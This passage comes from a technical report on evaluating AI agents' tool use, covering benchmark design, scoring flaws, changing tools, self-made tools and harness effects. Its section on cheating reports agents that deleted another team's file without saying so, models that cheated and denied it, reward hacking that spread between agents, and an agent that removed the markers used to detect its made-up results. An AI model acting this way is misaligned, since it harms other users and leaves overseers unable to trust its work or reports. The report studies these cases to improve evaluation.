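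For a whole test, the evaluator calculates the measure for each task and averages the results. Calculating it from the overall success rate instead can give a very different answer. On DynamicMCPBench, the best agent succeeded three times out of three on 51% of the tasks, and the strongest agents' single-attempt success rates were only 7 to 8 points higher than their three-out-of-three rates. If every task were equally hard, an agent with a single-attempt rate of 59% would succeed three times in a row only about 21% of the time. The agents evidently succeeded consistently on some tasks and failed consistently on others. This helps a deployer, who can find out which tasks an agent does reliably and assign only those.

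### How small errors add up

Suppose a task takes 50 steps, each step goes right 98% of the time, and any error ruins the result. If errors are independent, the chance of success is

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

An agent with a 2% error rate would then fail nearly two thirds of such tasks. Reducing the error rate to 1% would raise the chance of success to 61%.

The calculation assumes that agents can't repair errors, but they often read an error message and try again. If the agent repairs four out of five errors, only 0.4% of steps leave an unrepaired error, and the chance of success rises to $0.996^{50}$, or about 0.82. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful because an agent that misreads a policy early on may make the same mistake in every later step. Evaluators therefore can't predict success on long tasks from accuracy on single calls.

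Recovery also depends on the environment. The agent in the Rossi task received a clear sign of its error, but noticing it didn't help because the shop did not allow a second exchange. An evaluator can record how many errors occur in each run, how many the agent notices and how many it repairs. A low repair rate may mean that the agent is careless or that its tools have no undo, which are problems with different remedies.

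Kamiński and colleagues found that success rates fell as tasks needed longer chains of tools. Averaged over 24 models, the rate was 39% with one or two tools, 23% with three or four, and 13% with five or more. This decline is slower than a fixed error rate per tool would produce. If the short chains averaged 1.5 tools and the medium ones 3.5, a fixed rate that gave 39% on the short chains would give about 11% on the medium ones, compared with the actual 23%. The difference is probably partly because the average mixes weak models, which fail nearly every task, with strong ones, whose success rates fall less as the chain grows.

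### Four tests and their scores

Toolathlon, MCP-Atlas, OSWorld and DynamicMCPBench all give agents whole tasks, but they differ in what the agent operates and what earns a point.

| Test | Tasks | What the agent operates | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon | 108 | 604 tools in 32 applications, over about 20 turns | The final state matches what a script requires |
| MCP-Atlas | 1,000 | Tools on about 40 MCP servers, over 3 to 6 turns | Each correct claim, with partial credit |
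| OSWorld | 369 in the original version | A desktop computer, through its screen, mouse and keyboard | The final state passes a script's check |
| DynamicMCPBench | 750 | Tools on 121 MCP servers | All required effects occur, in three attempts out of three |

In a typical Toolathlon task, the agent must find homework in an inbox, run each student's program and enter a grade of 10 or 0 in the course software, using only the latest submission from anyone who submitted twice. Many of the instructions are deliberately vague. For example, the agent might have to add job applicants to a database and work out the right format from the existing entries. When the test was released in October 2025, the best model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, completed 38.6% of the tasks. Models have since improved so much that this figure only describes how hard the tasks were for agents at the time.

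MCP-Atlas gives partial credit, which makes its scores hard to compare with Toolathlon's. An agent that gets three of four facts right earns most of the credit in MCP-Atlas but may earn none in Toolathlon. Partial credit shows more about a weak agent's progress, while all-or-nothing scoring is closer to what a user cares about when a half-finished task is useless.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* has the newest OSWorld scores, for version 2.1 of the test. The same comparison includes AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, but not Toolathlon or MCP-Atlas.

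| Model | OSWorld 2.1 | AutomationBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 89.3% | 51.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.2% | 42.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.5% | 31.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 81.5% | 53.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79.5% | 41.4% |

Anthropic labels the OSWorld figures "offline set, partial", so they are not comparable with scores for the full test. The comparison uses GPT-6 Astra rather than the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Gemini 4 Carbon comes fourth of five on OSWorld but first on AutomationBench, so a buyer should look for the test that most resembles the intended work. Fable 5.2 gained 6 points over Fable 5.1 on OSWorld and 20 on AutomationBench. OSWorld has less room for improvement, and a two-point gap near the top may reflect a few faulty tasks more than a difference between the models.

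DynamicMCPBench is the most unusual of the four because models write the tasks. One model attempts a goal on live servers, and another turns each successful run into a list of effects that any correct solution must produce. The list may also contain forbidden effects, such as deleting the wrong file, and an agent that causes one fails the task outright. A program then checks other agents' runs against the list and accepts different tools if they have the same effect.

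The top score, from July 2026, is 51.2%, by Qwen3.7-Max. GLM-5.1 came second with 50.3%, but its score falls to 46.4% without the tasks that models from its own family wrote. The only Anthropic and OpenAI models tested were small ones, Claude Haiku 4.5 (41.1%) and GPT-5.4-mini (25.7%), so the results do not show how well the best current agents would do. The scoring program is also strict. Human reviewers agreed with about 95% of its passes but only 74% of its verdicts overall, because it failed many runs that they would have passed. An agent that sensibly asks the user to clarify a request can also fail.

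### Points for doing nothing

Some of τ-bench's airline customers ask for things the agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The correct final database for these tasks is the same as the starting one, so an agent can pass by doing nothing. Zhu and colleagues tested this with an agent that returned only empty responses, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. An agent that output all the data passed 40% and 9.6%, because the answer check accepts the required text anywhere in the replies.

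Several models have scored lower than the empty responses. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 14 models on the 50 airline tasks, and GPT-5 scored 30% and o3 scored 20%. These models attempted the tasks and sometimes changed the database when they should have left it alone, a mistake that an agent giving only empty responses cannot make. Their lower scores therefore don't show that they are worse at customer service than an agent that does nothing.

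High scores are also hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 27 of the 50 tasks (54%). The empty agent passes 19, so Opus 4.1 may have solved as few as 8 or as many as 27 of the 31 tasks that required some work. Evaluators can avoid this problem by running an empty agent first and publishing its score beside the others. They can also report refusals separately and require the agent to tell the customer why it is refusing.

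Other agent tests have flaws like those in the airline tasks. A 2025 audit by Zhu and colleagues found that in seven of ten widely used agent tests, a pass did not reliably mean that the agent had completed the task. Seven of the ten also had tasks that were impossible or had shortcuts. On SWE-Lancer, one of the ten, an agent could score 100% without completing any task. Applying the audit's checklist to CVE-Bench, a security test that was still in development, reduced the overestimation of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

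### Services that change between runs

A test that uses live services can become wrong even if nobody changes it. Kamiński and colleagues repeated 246 recorded runs on the original servers. Of the 938 calls that completed, 33% had the same effect as before. Nearly all the rest still worked but returned something different, and fewer than 1% failed because a tool or its data had changed or vanished. Results stayed the same 90% of the time on servers for software developers, compared with 19–25% on servers that search academic and government sources. A fixed reference answer about academic papers would therefore go out of date much sooner than one about a software library.

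Live testing also makes comparisons unfair, because an agent tested in March faces a different task from one tested in June. Kamiński and colleagues avoid this by replaying recorded results, so that every agent gets the same response to the same call. But an agent may try something sensible that nobody recorded, and it then receives an error. For a few tasks, such as those on train times or a company's current shareholders, Toolathlon instead uses a script that looks up the correct answer at the time of the test. This keeps the tasks realistic but makes the score depend on the script's own access to the service.

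A reasonable compromise for a deployer is to compare models on frozen copies and run a small live test to check that the chosen model still works. The live test can also catch changes to the tools, which a frozen copy would hide.

### Cheating on the test

Agents sometimes satisfy the check without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. A state check that measured only free space would have passed the run.

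| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The uncertainty is large enough that neighbouring models could belong in a different order, but far too small to explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table. For Opus 5.5, the plausible range is 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

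Subtracting these rates from a model's score on another test would be a mistake, because Gray Swan wrote its scenarios to measure cheating and other tests may offer more or less temptation. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that, in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found cheating by all five frontier models it tested on security tasks. Most of the models did not admit it when asked, so asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check.

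An agent's instructions and what it sees other agents do also affect how often it cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models. When the instructions stated that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated before they had seen any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. Evaluators should therefore keep runs separate, because cheats could spread between agents through a shared folder or message board. Faisal describes an extreme case from July 2026, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive a security test's scorer.

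Detecting cheating usually means having a person or a judging model read the transcripts, and either can miss it. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) plants shortcuts in tasks from Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, so that software can detect when an agent takes one. The count is reliable for the planted shortcuts but may miss others that the agent finds for itself. An evaluator can catch some of those by reading a sample of successful runs, which people tend to skip because there seems to be nothing to explain.

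## Testing unfamiliar, improvised and self-made tools

An agent's success with a practised tool is weak evidence of how it will do with a new one. A model trained on thousands of calendar tasks may have learned only to call `list_events` and then `update_event`, which is enough to pass most calendar tests. Testers can tell whether it understands how the two calls are related only when something changes, such as when the firm switches to different calendar software, the tool lacks a description, or the agent has to manage without the right tool.

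### Stereotyped and flexible tool use

Biologists face the same problem with animals. John Alcock, who wrote one of the early definitions of tool use in 1972, divided it into two kinds. In stereotyped use, animals inherit a behaviour and hardly vary it. Antlions, for example, are insects that throw sand to capture prey in much the same way every time. In flexible use, an individual learns the behaviour and adjusts it to the situation. A young chimpanzee learns to crack nuts by watching its parents, and varies how it cracks them.

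Cabrera-Álvarez and Clayton (2020), in *Neural Processes Underlying Tool Use in Humans, Macaques, and Corvids*, report that insects and fish mostly show stereotyped tool use, while flexible use occurs mostly in birds and primates. They caution that many examples of primate tool use may not need high cognitive abilities, because an animal can learn what an object is good for by handling it or watching others.

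Qin and colleagues similarly divide robot tool use into non-causal and causal. If the target is moved further away, a robot that has learned to push a block non-causally repeats the same push, while one that has learned the relation between the push and its effect pushes further. Qin and colleagues avoid calling flexible tool use in animals "causal" because the mechanism behind it is unknown.

They then divide causal use into eight types. The first four involve one tool and one action, and the others involve several tools, actions or goals.

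| Type | What the robot has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Use a known tool on a known task, adjusting to the desired effect | Push a block further |
| Transferable | Use another tool of the same kind | Pour from a mug of a different shape |
| Improvisatory | Use an object made for something else | Drive a nail with a screwdriver's handle |
| Deductive | Use an unfamiliar tool on an unfamiliar task, without demonstrations | Work out the use from physical knowledge |
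| Combined | Use several tools at once | Pound a nut with a rock on a hard surface |
| Sequential | Use several tools in order | Break into a beehive, open the honey chambers, extract the honey |
| Selection | Choose the best of several tools | Pick the hammer from a full toolbox |
| Manufacturing | Modify or combine objects to make a tool | Join two sticks to reach further |

The last four are not in order of difficulty, since a plan with ten tools may be harder than joining two parts.

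Most of these types have a software equivalent. An agent that can use Google Calendar needs transferable use when the firm switches to another provider. If it has no email tool, it needs improvisatory use to send a guest a message by writing it in the description of a calendar event.

### Tools without instructions

Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *OpaqueToolsBench*, tested whether agents can learn to use poorly documented tools by trying them. The test, released in February 2026, has three parts:

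- **Functions.** These come from the Berkeley test, with names such as `function_1` and most or all of the documentation removed.
- **Chess engines.** At each turn the agent picks one of several engines, which plays a move for it. In one version, each of four engines plays well in one phase of the game and makes random legal moves in the others. In another version, three engines differ in strength.
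- **Search tools.** Each one searches a different part of a document collection.

The agent attempts a task, a second model, the editor, uses the record to rewrite the tool descriptions, and the agent tries again with the new ones. For the functions, the editor receives only the tools' output, while for chess and search it also receives the right answer or a score on a set of training tasks. The table gives results for GPT-5.

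| Test | Before learning | After learning | With full documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions with a description but no parameter names: tasks completed | 0% | 86% | 95% |
| Chess engines for different phases: best engine chosen | 23.5% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| Chess engines of different strengths: best engine chosen | 24.9% | 29.1% | 100% |
| Nine specialised search tools: correct answers | 18.1% | 21.9% | 22.5% |
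| The same nine, plus a full search: correct answers | 21.8% | 22.1% | 27.8% |

The large improvement on functions may not require much understanding. GPT-5 began by repeatedly calling the functions without any inputs. Error messages often name a missing input, so an agent could achieve most of the improvement by reading the message and trying again. The chess engines give no such messages, and the agent's performance on them stayed well below its performance with full documentation.

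The chess results also show that an agent's scores can rise even when the editor describes its tools wrongly. The opening engine plays strongly only when at least 26 pieces remain besides the kings. The editor described it as best "in simplified positions, especially endgames", which is when it plays random moves. The descriptions of the other three engines were more accurate, which probably explains why the agent improved anyway. In the version with engines of different strengths, the editor recommended the weakest engine for decisive attacks and the strongest for defence, although the strongest is the best choice for both.

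An evaluator can ask the agent to describe a tool after using it, and compare the description with what the tool does. The evaluator can also ask the agent to predict the tool's output for a new input before calling it. Both checks should take place in a test account, because trying out an unfamiliar tool can have real effects.

### Tools that change between versions

A tool that an agent uses well today may change by next month. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced the published versions of 515 MCP servers. Of the tools in the first versions, 32.5% had changed by the latest version and 22.1% had been removed.

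Their test, from July 2026, measures how such changes affect agents. It has 201 tasks on 123 servers with 1,272 tools. Old versions of real servers often no longer run, so Liu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 rewrite the servers' code in rounds. Each round made one kind of change, such as adding a tool, altering a parameter or rewording a description, and was supposed to preserve what the tools already did. Another model then scored, from 1 to 10, how well each agent completed its tasks. The table shows results for five of the twelve models.

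| Model | Original servers | After five rounds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.77 | −5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.24 | −14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.18 | −14% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.16 | +2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.38 | 3.41 | +1% |

The three strongest models performed almost equally well on the original servers, but Opus 4.6's performance fell much less than that of the other two. Qwen's performance was stable but poor throughout.

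One task shows how an agent can go wrong even when its tools work. A user wants morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original server, the agent passed the cities to `get-tickets` and received every train between them. The revised description still allowed names but added that another tool could look up station codes. The agent looked up the codes, searched between a single pair of stations and missed the other trains, so its score fell from perfect to 5.

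Every call in that run was valid, which fits the wider pattern. For the three strongest models, errors in planning and in interpreting results each rose by about a third, while wrong tool choices and badly formed calls hardly increased. On average, adding a tool lowered scores by 0.96 points, rewording a tool's description by 0.81, and removing a tool by only 0.13.

Liu and colleagues interpret the decline as a failure to adapt, but the design doesn't quite support this. Each run starts with only the task and the current tool descriptions, so the agent has no earlier habits from the test to unlearn. They also created the tasks for the original servers and discarded those that could not be solved with the original tools, so almost any change would tend to lower the scores.

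In their check on real servers, scores also varied by version, but here GPT-5.4 did better on the current versions (7.56) than on older releases (6.63). In both comparisons, agents did best on the version the tasks were written for. Even so, the results are good evidence that a test score applies to a particular version of the tools. A deployer should therefore repeat some tests after an update, even if every old call still works.

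### Improvised physical tools

A physical object usually comes without a list of its uses, so an agent has to discover or infer them. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known example of discovery, OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment. Two teams of simulated agents played in a world with walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each moment, the hiders gained a point if they were all out of sight and lost one if a seeker saw any of them. The seekers' score was the reverse. Neither team earned points for touching an object.

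The agents learned by reinforcement learning over hundreds of millions of rounds. The hiders began to barricade themselves in with boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls. The hiders then learned to lock the ramps in place before the seekers could move. Much later, the seekers exploited a quirk in the simulated physics to stand on a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. The hiders then learned to lock the boxes too.

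This shows that tool use can arise from a goal and competition, without anyone teaching it. It is weak evidence of understanding, because trial and error on that scale can find a useful sequence of actions even if the agents don't understand why it works. Baker and colleagues also tested the trained agents on five new tasks, such as counting objects and building from a plan. On only three of them did the agents learn faster or perform better in the end than agents trained from scratch.

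*PhysToolBench* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether vision-language models, which read images as well as text, can infer which objects would work as tools. The 32 models tested were shown pictures of numbered objects and had to choose the ones a task required, or answer "None". The hardest questions leave out the usual tool. To tighten a flat-head screw without a screwdriver, for example, the model should choose a coin. The best model on these questions, o3, got 49.5% right, while five people scored between 82% and 89%. On questions with an ordinary tool in the picture, o3 scored 93%.

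The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the gap between ordinary and improvised tools is a reason to test the two kinds of tool separately. Models may also answer correctly from memory, since using a coin this way is a familiar household trick. A better test of understanding would vary the objects, for instance by offering only a coin too thick for the slot.

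Some of the questions show a damaged tool, such as a cracked plunger, and the correct answer is "None". Prismatic-7B, a small model, scored highest on these, at 56%, because it tended to answer "None" to everything. It got only 1% of the improvisation questions right.

In *ToolDex*, Elmoghany, Li and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on recordings of people who used whatever objects were at hand. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each scored 80% at naming the tool the person had used. The scoring is generous because a model could list several tools and be marked right if any of them matched, so a model that listed every object on the table would have scored 100%. It can also be too strict, since a sensible substitute that nobody used in the recording gets no credit. *Beyond APIs* (2026) avoids the first problem by requiring the exact set of tools in a workable order.

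Naming a tool is also much easier than using it. One robotics model chose a sensible path to a mortar and pestle but left out the repeated grinding needed to crush the nuts. Elmoghany and colleagues also compared four ways of teaching a robot hand from the recordings, on six tasks with mostly ordinary tools. Copying the person's movements directly succeeded 14.0% of the time, and training a robot to imitate the copied movements succeeded only 4.6% of the time. Two methods that added practice by reinforcement learning reached 40.5% and 55.1%. The better of these scooped nuts in 66.8% of attempts with a ladle but 31.3% with a scooper, so success with one tool did not predict similar success with another, even for the same job.

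### Agents that write their own tools

In software, an agent that lacks a tool can often write one. The agent usually writes a function, tests it, stores it with a description, and retrieves it later for similar tasks.

Voyager, a 2023 system that played the video game Minecraft, was an early example of an AI system making its own tools. GPT-4 wrote a short program for a task such as crafting a pickaxe, and the harness ran it in the game. If the program failed, GPT-4 received the error messages and the state of the game and tried again. Once a second call to GPT-4 judged the task complete, the harness saved the program in a library, where later programs could call it. Voyager collected 3.3 times as many different items as earlier agents. In a new world, it completed unfamiliar tasks in fewer attempts with the library than without it, which is evidence that the stored programs were useful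 beyond their original tasks.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, from 2025, applied the cycle to an agent's own tools. It started with a coding agent that had a command line and a simple file editor. The agent rewrote parts of its own code, including the editor, and the system tested each new version on programming tasks. The system kept working versions in an archive and chose starting points for further changes from it. After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software, had risen from 20% to 50%.

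*VLMgineer* (2025) describes a physical version of this cycle, in which a model designs a tool and the robot movements for using it. In one experiment, people described a design in words, the model turned the description into five tools with ten sets of movements each, and the researchers kept the combination that scored best. Picking the best of fifty attempts can produce a good tool even if the model can't tell in advance which design will work.

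The check is the most fragile step, because the agent will reuse whatever passes it. Suppose the calendar assistant writes a function that moves all of a day's meetings, tests it on a day with three ordinary meetings, and stores it. When the function is first used on a day with a recurring meeting, it might move the whole series. An agent can also learn to defeat the check. In an experiment to stop the Darwin Gödel Machine from making up tool results, one version removed the markers that the researchers used to detect made-up results. An evaluator should therefore test stored functions on new inputs and keep the check where the agent cannot edit it.

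A self-made tool lets the agent do more things easily, but it normally runs with the permissions the agent already has. It still needs its own entry in the inventory, because it may persist after the session and no vendor's list will include it.

Agents also help people write tools for general use. In *How are AI agents used?*, the share of new public MCP servers with signs of AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Stein looked for four kinds of evidence in each server's public code history:

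- a line crediting an AI coding agent as co-author of a change
- a settings file for such an agent, such as `CLAUDE.md`
- changes submitted from an AI agent's own account
- a mention of an AI coding tool in the notes on a change

One piece of evidence from the first 30 days was enough to count a server. The method misses code that a developer copied from a chat window, and it can count a server because of a passing mention. As a check, Stein ran a commercial detector of AI-written text on the introductory documents of 197 servers. The detector flagged 85, and the code-history method had identified only 24 of those. The two methods measure different things, since a person may write the code and have a chatbot write the introduction, but the result suggests that the 62% figure is more likely too low than too high.

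The rise from 6% is less certain than the latest share. Claude Code, which accounts for 69% of the AI-assisted servers, came out only in February 2025, and coding agents often sign their changes automatically. Some of the increase probably comes from developers moving from chat windows, which leave no trace, to agents that sign their work. The figures also don't show that agents decided which tools to make. In most cases a person presumably wanted the server and had an agent help write it. If agents start making private tools whenever they need them, public servers will reveal less about what agents can do, and Stein expects this way of monitoring them to stop being useful.

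## Separating the model's ability from its tools and setup

A score on a task with tools depends on the model, the harness, the tools, and the time and money the evaluator allowed. To find out how much one of these matters, an evaluator has to change it and keep the rest fixed. Developers often publish only one of the two scores needed for this comparison, and when they publish both, they have usually changed more than one thing.

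### The same exam with and without tools

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many academic subjects. Some developers report two scores on it, one without tools and one with them, typically web search and code execution. R&D World collected four such pairs in mid-2026. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* gives a newer pair, for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813. The last column of the table shows the gain from tools divided by the share of questions the model got wrong without them.

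| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points | Gain as a share of earlier errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 | 13% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 | 30% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 | 18% |

Measured in points, the gain is smaller for models that do better without tools. This is partly because a model that already answers 59% of the questions correctly has fewer errors left for tools to correct. The last column adjusts for this, and it shows nearly equal results for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. Only Mythos 5 is clearly lower, and a single model is weak evidence of a trend.

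DeepSeek's model and GPT-5.5 had almost the same score without tools, but tools added 17.3 points to DeepSeek's score and 10.8 to GPT-5.5's. So a model's score without tools doesn't determine how much it gains from them. DeepSeek's model may be better at searching, or its test may have offered better tools. Outsiders can't tell which, because DeepSeek's published description doesn't specify the tools.

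Chance also makes the gain from tools seem to shrink as the starting score rises, because a model that is unlucky in the run without tools gets too low a starting score and too large a gain. On 2,500 questions, a score near 60% has a margin of error of about plus or minus two points. That margin is enough to explain why Mythos 5 scored 0.2 points below Mythos Preview with tools, but not the difference between gains of 5.5 and 17.3 points.

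In the latest scores, Anthropic reports 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, 67.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra, all with tools. Its comparison has no matching scores without tools, so we can't use it to separate the models' ability from the help their tools give. Fable 5.2 scores nearly ten points higher than Mythos 5, but the improvement could come from knowing more, searching better or working for longer.

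Each gain is also a net figure. The 5.5-point gain for Mythos 5 could mean that tools corrected 5.5% of the answers and introduced no errors, or that they corrected 10% and made another 4.5% wrong. Comparing the two runs question by question, as Wu and colleagues did with web search, would show which happened.

### Other reasons why a score rises with tools

Many people have discussed Humanity's Last Exam online, so a model with web search may find an answer instead of working it out. A summary of Anthropic's test of Mythos Preview, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, describes two precautions. Anthropic blocked known sources that discuss the exam, and a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed every transcript for answers that seemed to come from such sources. Confirmed cases counted as wrong. This procedure is sensible, but it can miss an answer taken from an unblocked page if the reviewing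 model doesn't notice it.

Finding a relevant fact in a chemistry journal is different, because the search tool is meant for that. But the exam then measures how well the model can do research rather than what it knows.

The budget may change along with the tools. In the run with tools, Mythos Preview could use up to 3 million tokens per question, with the harness summarising the conversation every 50,000 tokens (compaction). The summary describes the run without tools simply as "reasoning only". If that run had a smaller budget, some of the 7.9 points may come from extra work that the model could have done without tools.

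Refusals can also distort a comparison. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the exam's questions in an independent test. Across such tests, it ranked at or near the top when answers from a substitute model, Claude Opus 4.8, replaced its refusals, but much lower when refusals counted as failures. Two runs that treat refusals differently would therefore show a gain or loss unrelated to tools.

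An evaluator can separate most of these causes with four runs: no tools, code execution only, search only, and both. All four need the same token limit and rule for refusals. If code execution alone raises the score, and the code has no internet access, the model can't have copied the answers from the web.

Comparing a model's scores with and without a tool is pointless when nobody could do the task without it. Wang and colleagues found one of the largest gains, 45.2 points, on ToolAlpaca, a test whose tasks were designed around particular tools. A model without those tools was bound to do badly, so the gain mostly reflects how the test was built.

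### The same model in two harnesses

Changing only the harness can change a score more than adding tools does. The clearest evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzle games. The games come without instructions, so the agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing, and it scores higher the fewer actions it takes compared with people. The standard version has no search engine or code interpreter, so the harness matters mainly because it determines what information the model keeps between moves.

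GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on this test, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this to memory. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

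OpenAI has an interest in this result because it sells the interface that includes both settings. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. ARC Prize later began publishing scores from two kinds of harness. The standard harness carries forward only the notes a model writes, while the "provider adapter" harness also carries over the model's reasoning and uses compaction to handle long conversations.

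*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% in the standard harness. Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%, respectively. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score in the standard harness, 81.2%. That is the only setup with scores for both Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so a buyer who compared the 81.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% would rank the two models in the wrong order for that setup.

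A harness does not add a fixed number of points that one could subtract from a model's score, as the results for the earlier GPT-6 Astra in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* show. The effort setting controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Effort setting | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
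| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The adapter adds 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort. Testers would conclude that effort matters a great deal for this model if they used only the standard harness, but hardly at all if they used the adapter.

Comparisons sometimes use different harnesses for different models without making this obvious. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A footnote explains that GPT-6 Astra ran in OpenAI's own harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol ran in the official one. When both models used the official harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. That 55-point gain is still large for one generation, but it is 37 points smaller than the table suggests.

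### The same functions as one tool or ten

How a developer divides functions into tools is also part of the setup. Paschalides, Symeonides and colleagues (2026) varied this division in *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark* while keeping the functions and data the same. They wrote 81 tasks in nine fields, such as smart homes, warehouses and healthcare, and tested nine small models on simulated MCP servers in 8,748 runs.

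In one task, a user asks a smart home to start its night security routine, which includes locking the doors, recording with the cameras, checking a sensor and setting up an alarm rule. The table shows the four versions of the smart-home tools, the number of calls in the reference solution for this task, and the average results over all tasks and models.

| Version | Example tools | Calls for the night routine | Tasks completed | Arguments correct | Runs with no tool call |
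|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 narrow tools | `set_device`, `read_sensor` | 8 | 42% | 20% | 10.2% |
| 4 tools for kinds of task | `set_room_mode`, `manage_automation` | 3 | 49% | 40% | 10.7% |
| 2 tools, one to read and one to change | `smart_home_query`, `smart_home_control` | 5 | 42% | 38% | 14.6% |
| 1 tool for everything | `smart_home` | 5 | 36% | 26% | 28.2% |

With ten narrow tools, the model has to choose among them and make many calls. With a single tool, it has no choice to make but must express the whole operation in the arguments. In more than a quarter of the single-tool runs, the models never called the tool, and some still reported finishing the task. Four tools worked best for eight of the nine models.

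The four-tool version probably helped partly because its tools do more per call. A call that sets a room to "night" replaces several decisions that the model would otherwise make one by one. This is good for the user, but it moves some of the planning from the model into the tool, so a higher score with such tools is not evidence of a more capable model.

Paschalides and colleagues conclude that the design of the tools can matter more than the size of the model, but their example doesn't support this. Llama 3.2, which has 3.2 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), did better with four tools than the 20.9-billion-parameter GPT-OSS did with a worse set. Llama also did better, by 61% to 44%, when both models had the four tools. GPT-OSS did poorly because 56% of its runs ended in errors, mostly from badly formed tool calls.

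All nine models are small enough to run on one modest graphics card, so the effects may be weaker for the best current models. The effects are unlikely to disappear, because Liu and colleagues found that adding a tool or rewording a description lowered the scores of much stronger models.

### What the gain costs

Two systems can improve equally with tools but use very different amounts of computation. Wang and colleagues made an early comparison in 2024, using published results for models that are now far out of date. With Toolformer's tools, scores rose by 30.4 points on arithmetic, 13.0 on questions about dates and 5.8 on general questions. Scores on multilingual questions fell by 0.2 points, even though these questions used about two thirds as many tokens per test question as arithmetic.

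The comparison also covered systems that write their own tools. On mathematics problems, CREATOR used 2.8 times as many tokens as TroVE but gained 4.5 points, compared with TroVE's 21.0. Wang and colleagues note that the ranking of methods can depend on whether one includes the computation used for training, which happens once, or counts only the computation for each use. A company that answers millions of questions should care mostly about the computation for each use.

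Average energy use per completed task can understate how much energy it takes to complete a few more tasks. In MCP-GRANITE's four-tool version, Qwen3 completed 79% of the tasks and Llama 3.2 completed 61%. Qwen3 used 14,544 joules per completed task and Llama used 621. Over 100 tasks, Qwen3 would complete 18 more and use about 1.1 million joules more. That is roughly 62,000 joules for each extra task, about 100 times Llama's average. Whether the extra energy is worth using depends on the consequences of a failed task.

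A better result can cost less. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra's run on ARC-AGI-3 cost $26,098 in the standard harness and $17,332 with the adapter, because the adapter let the model keep its earlier reasoning instead of repeating it.

### Whose ability is it?

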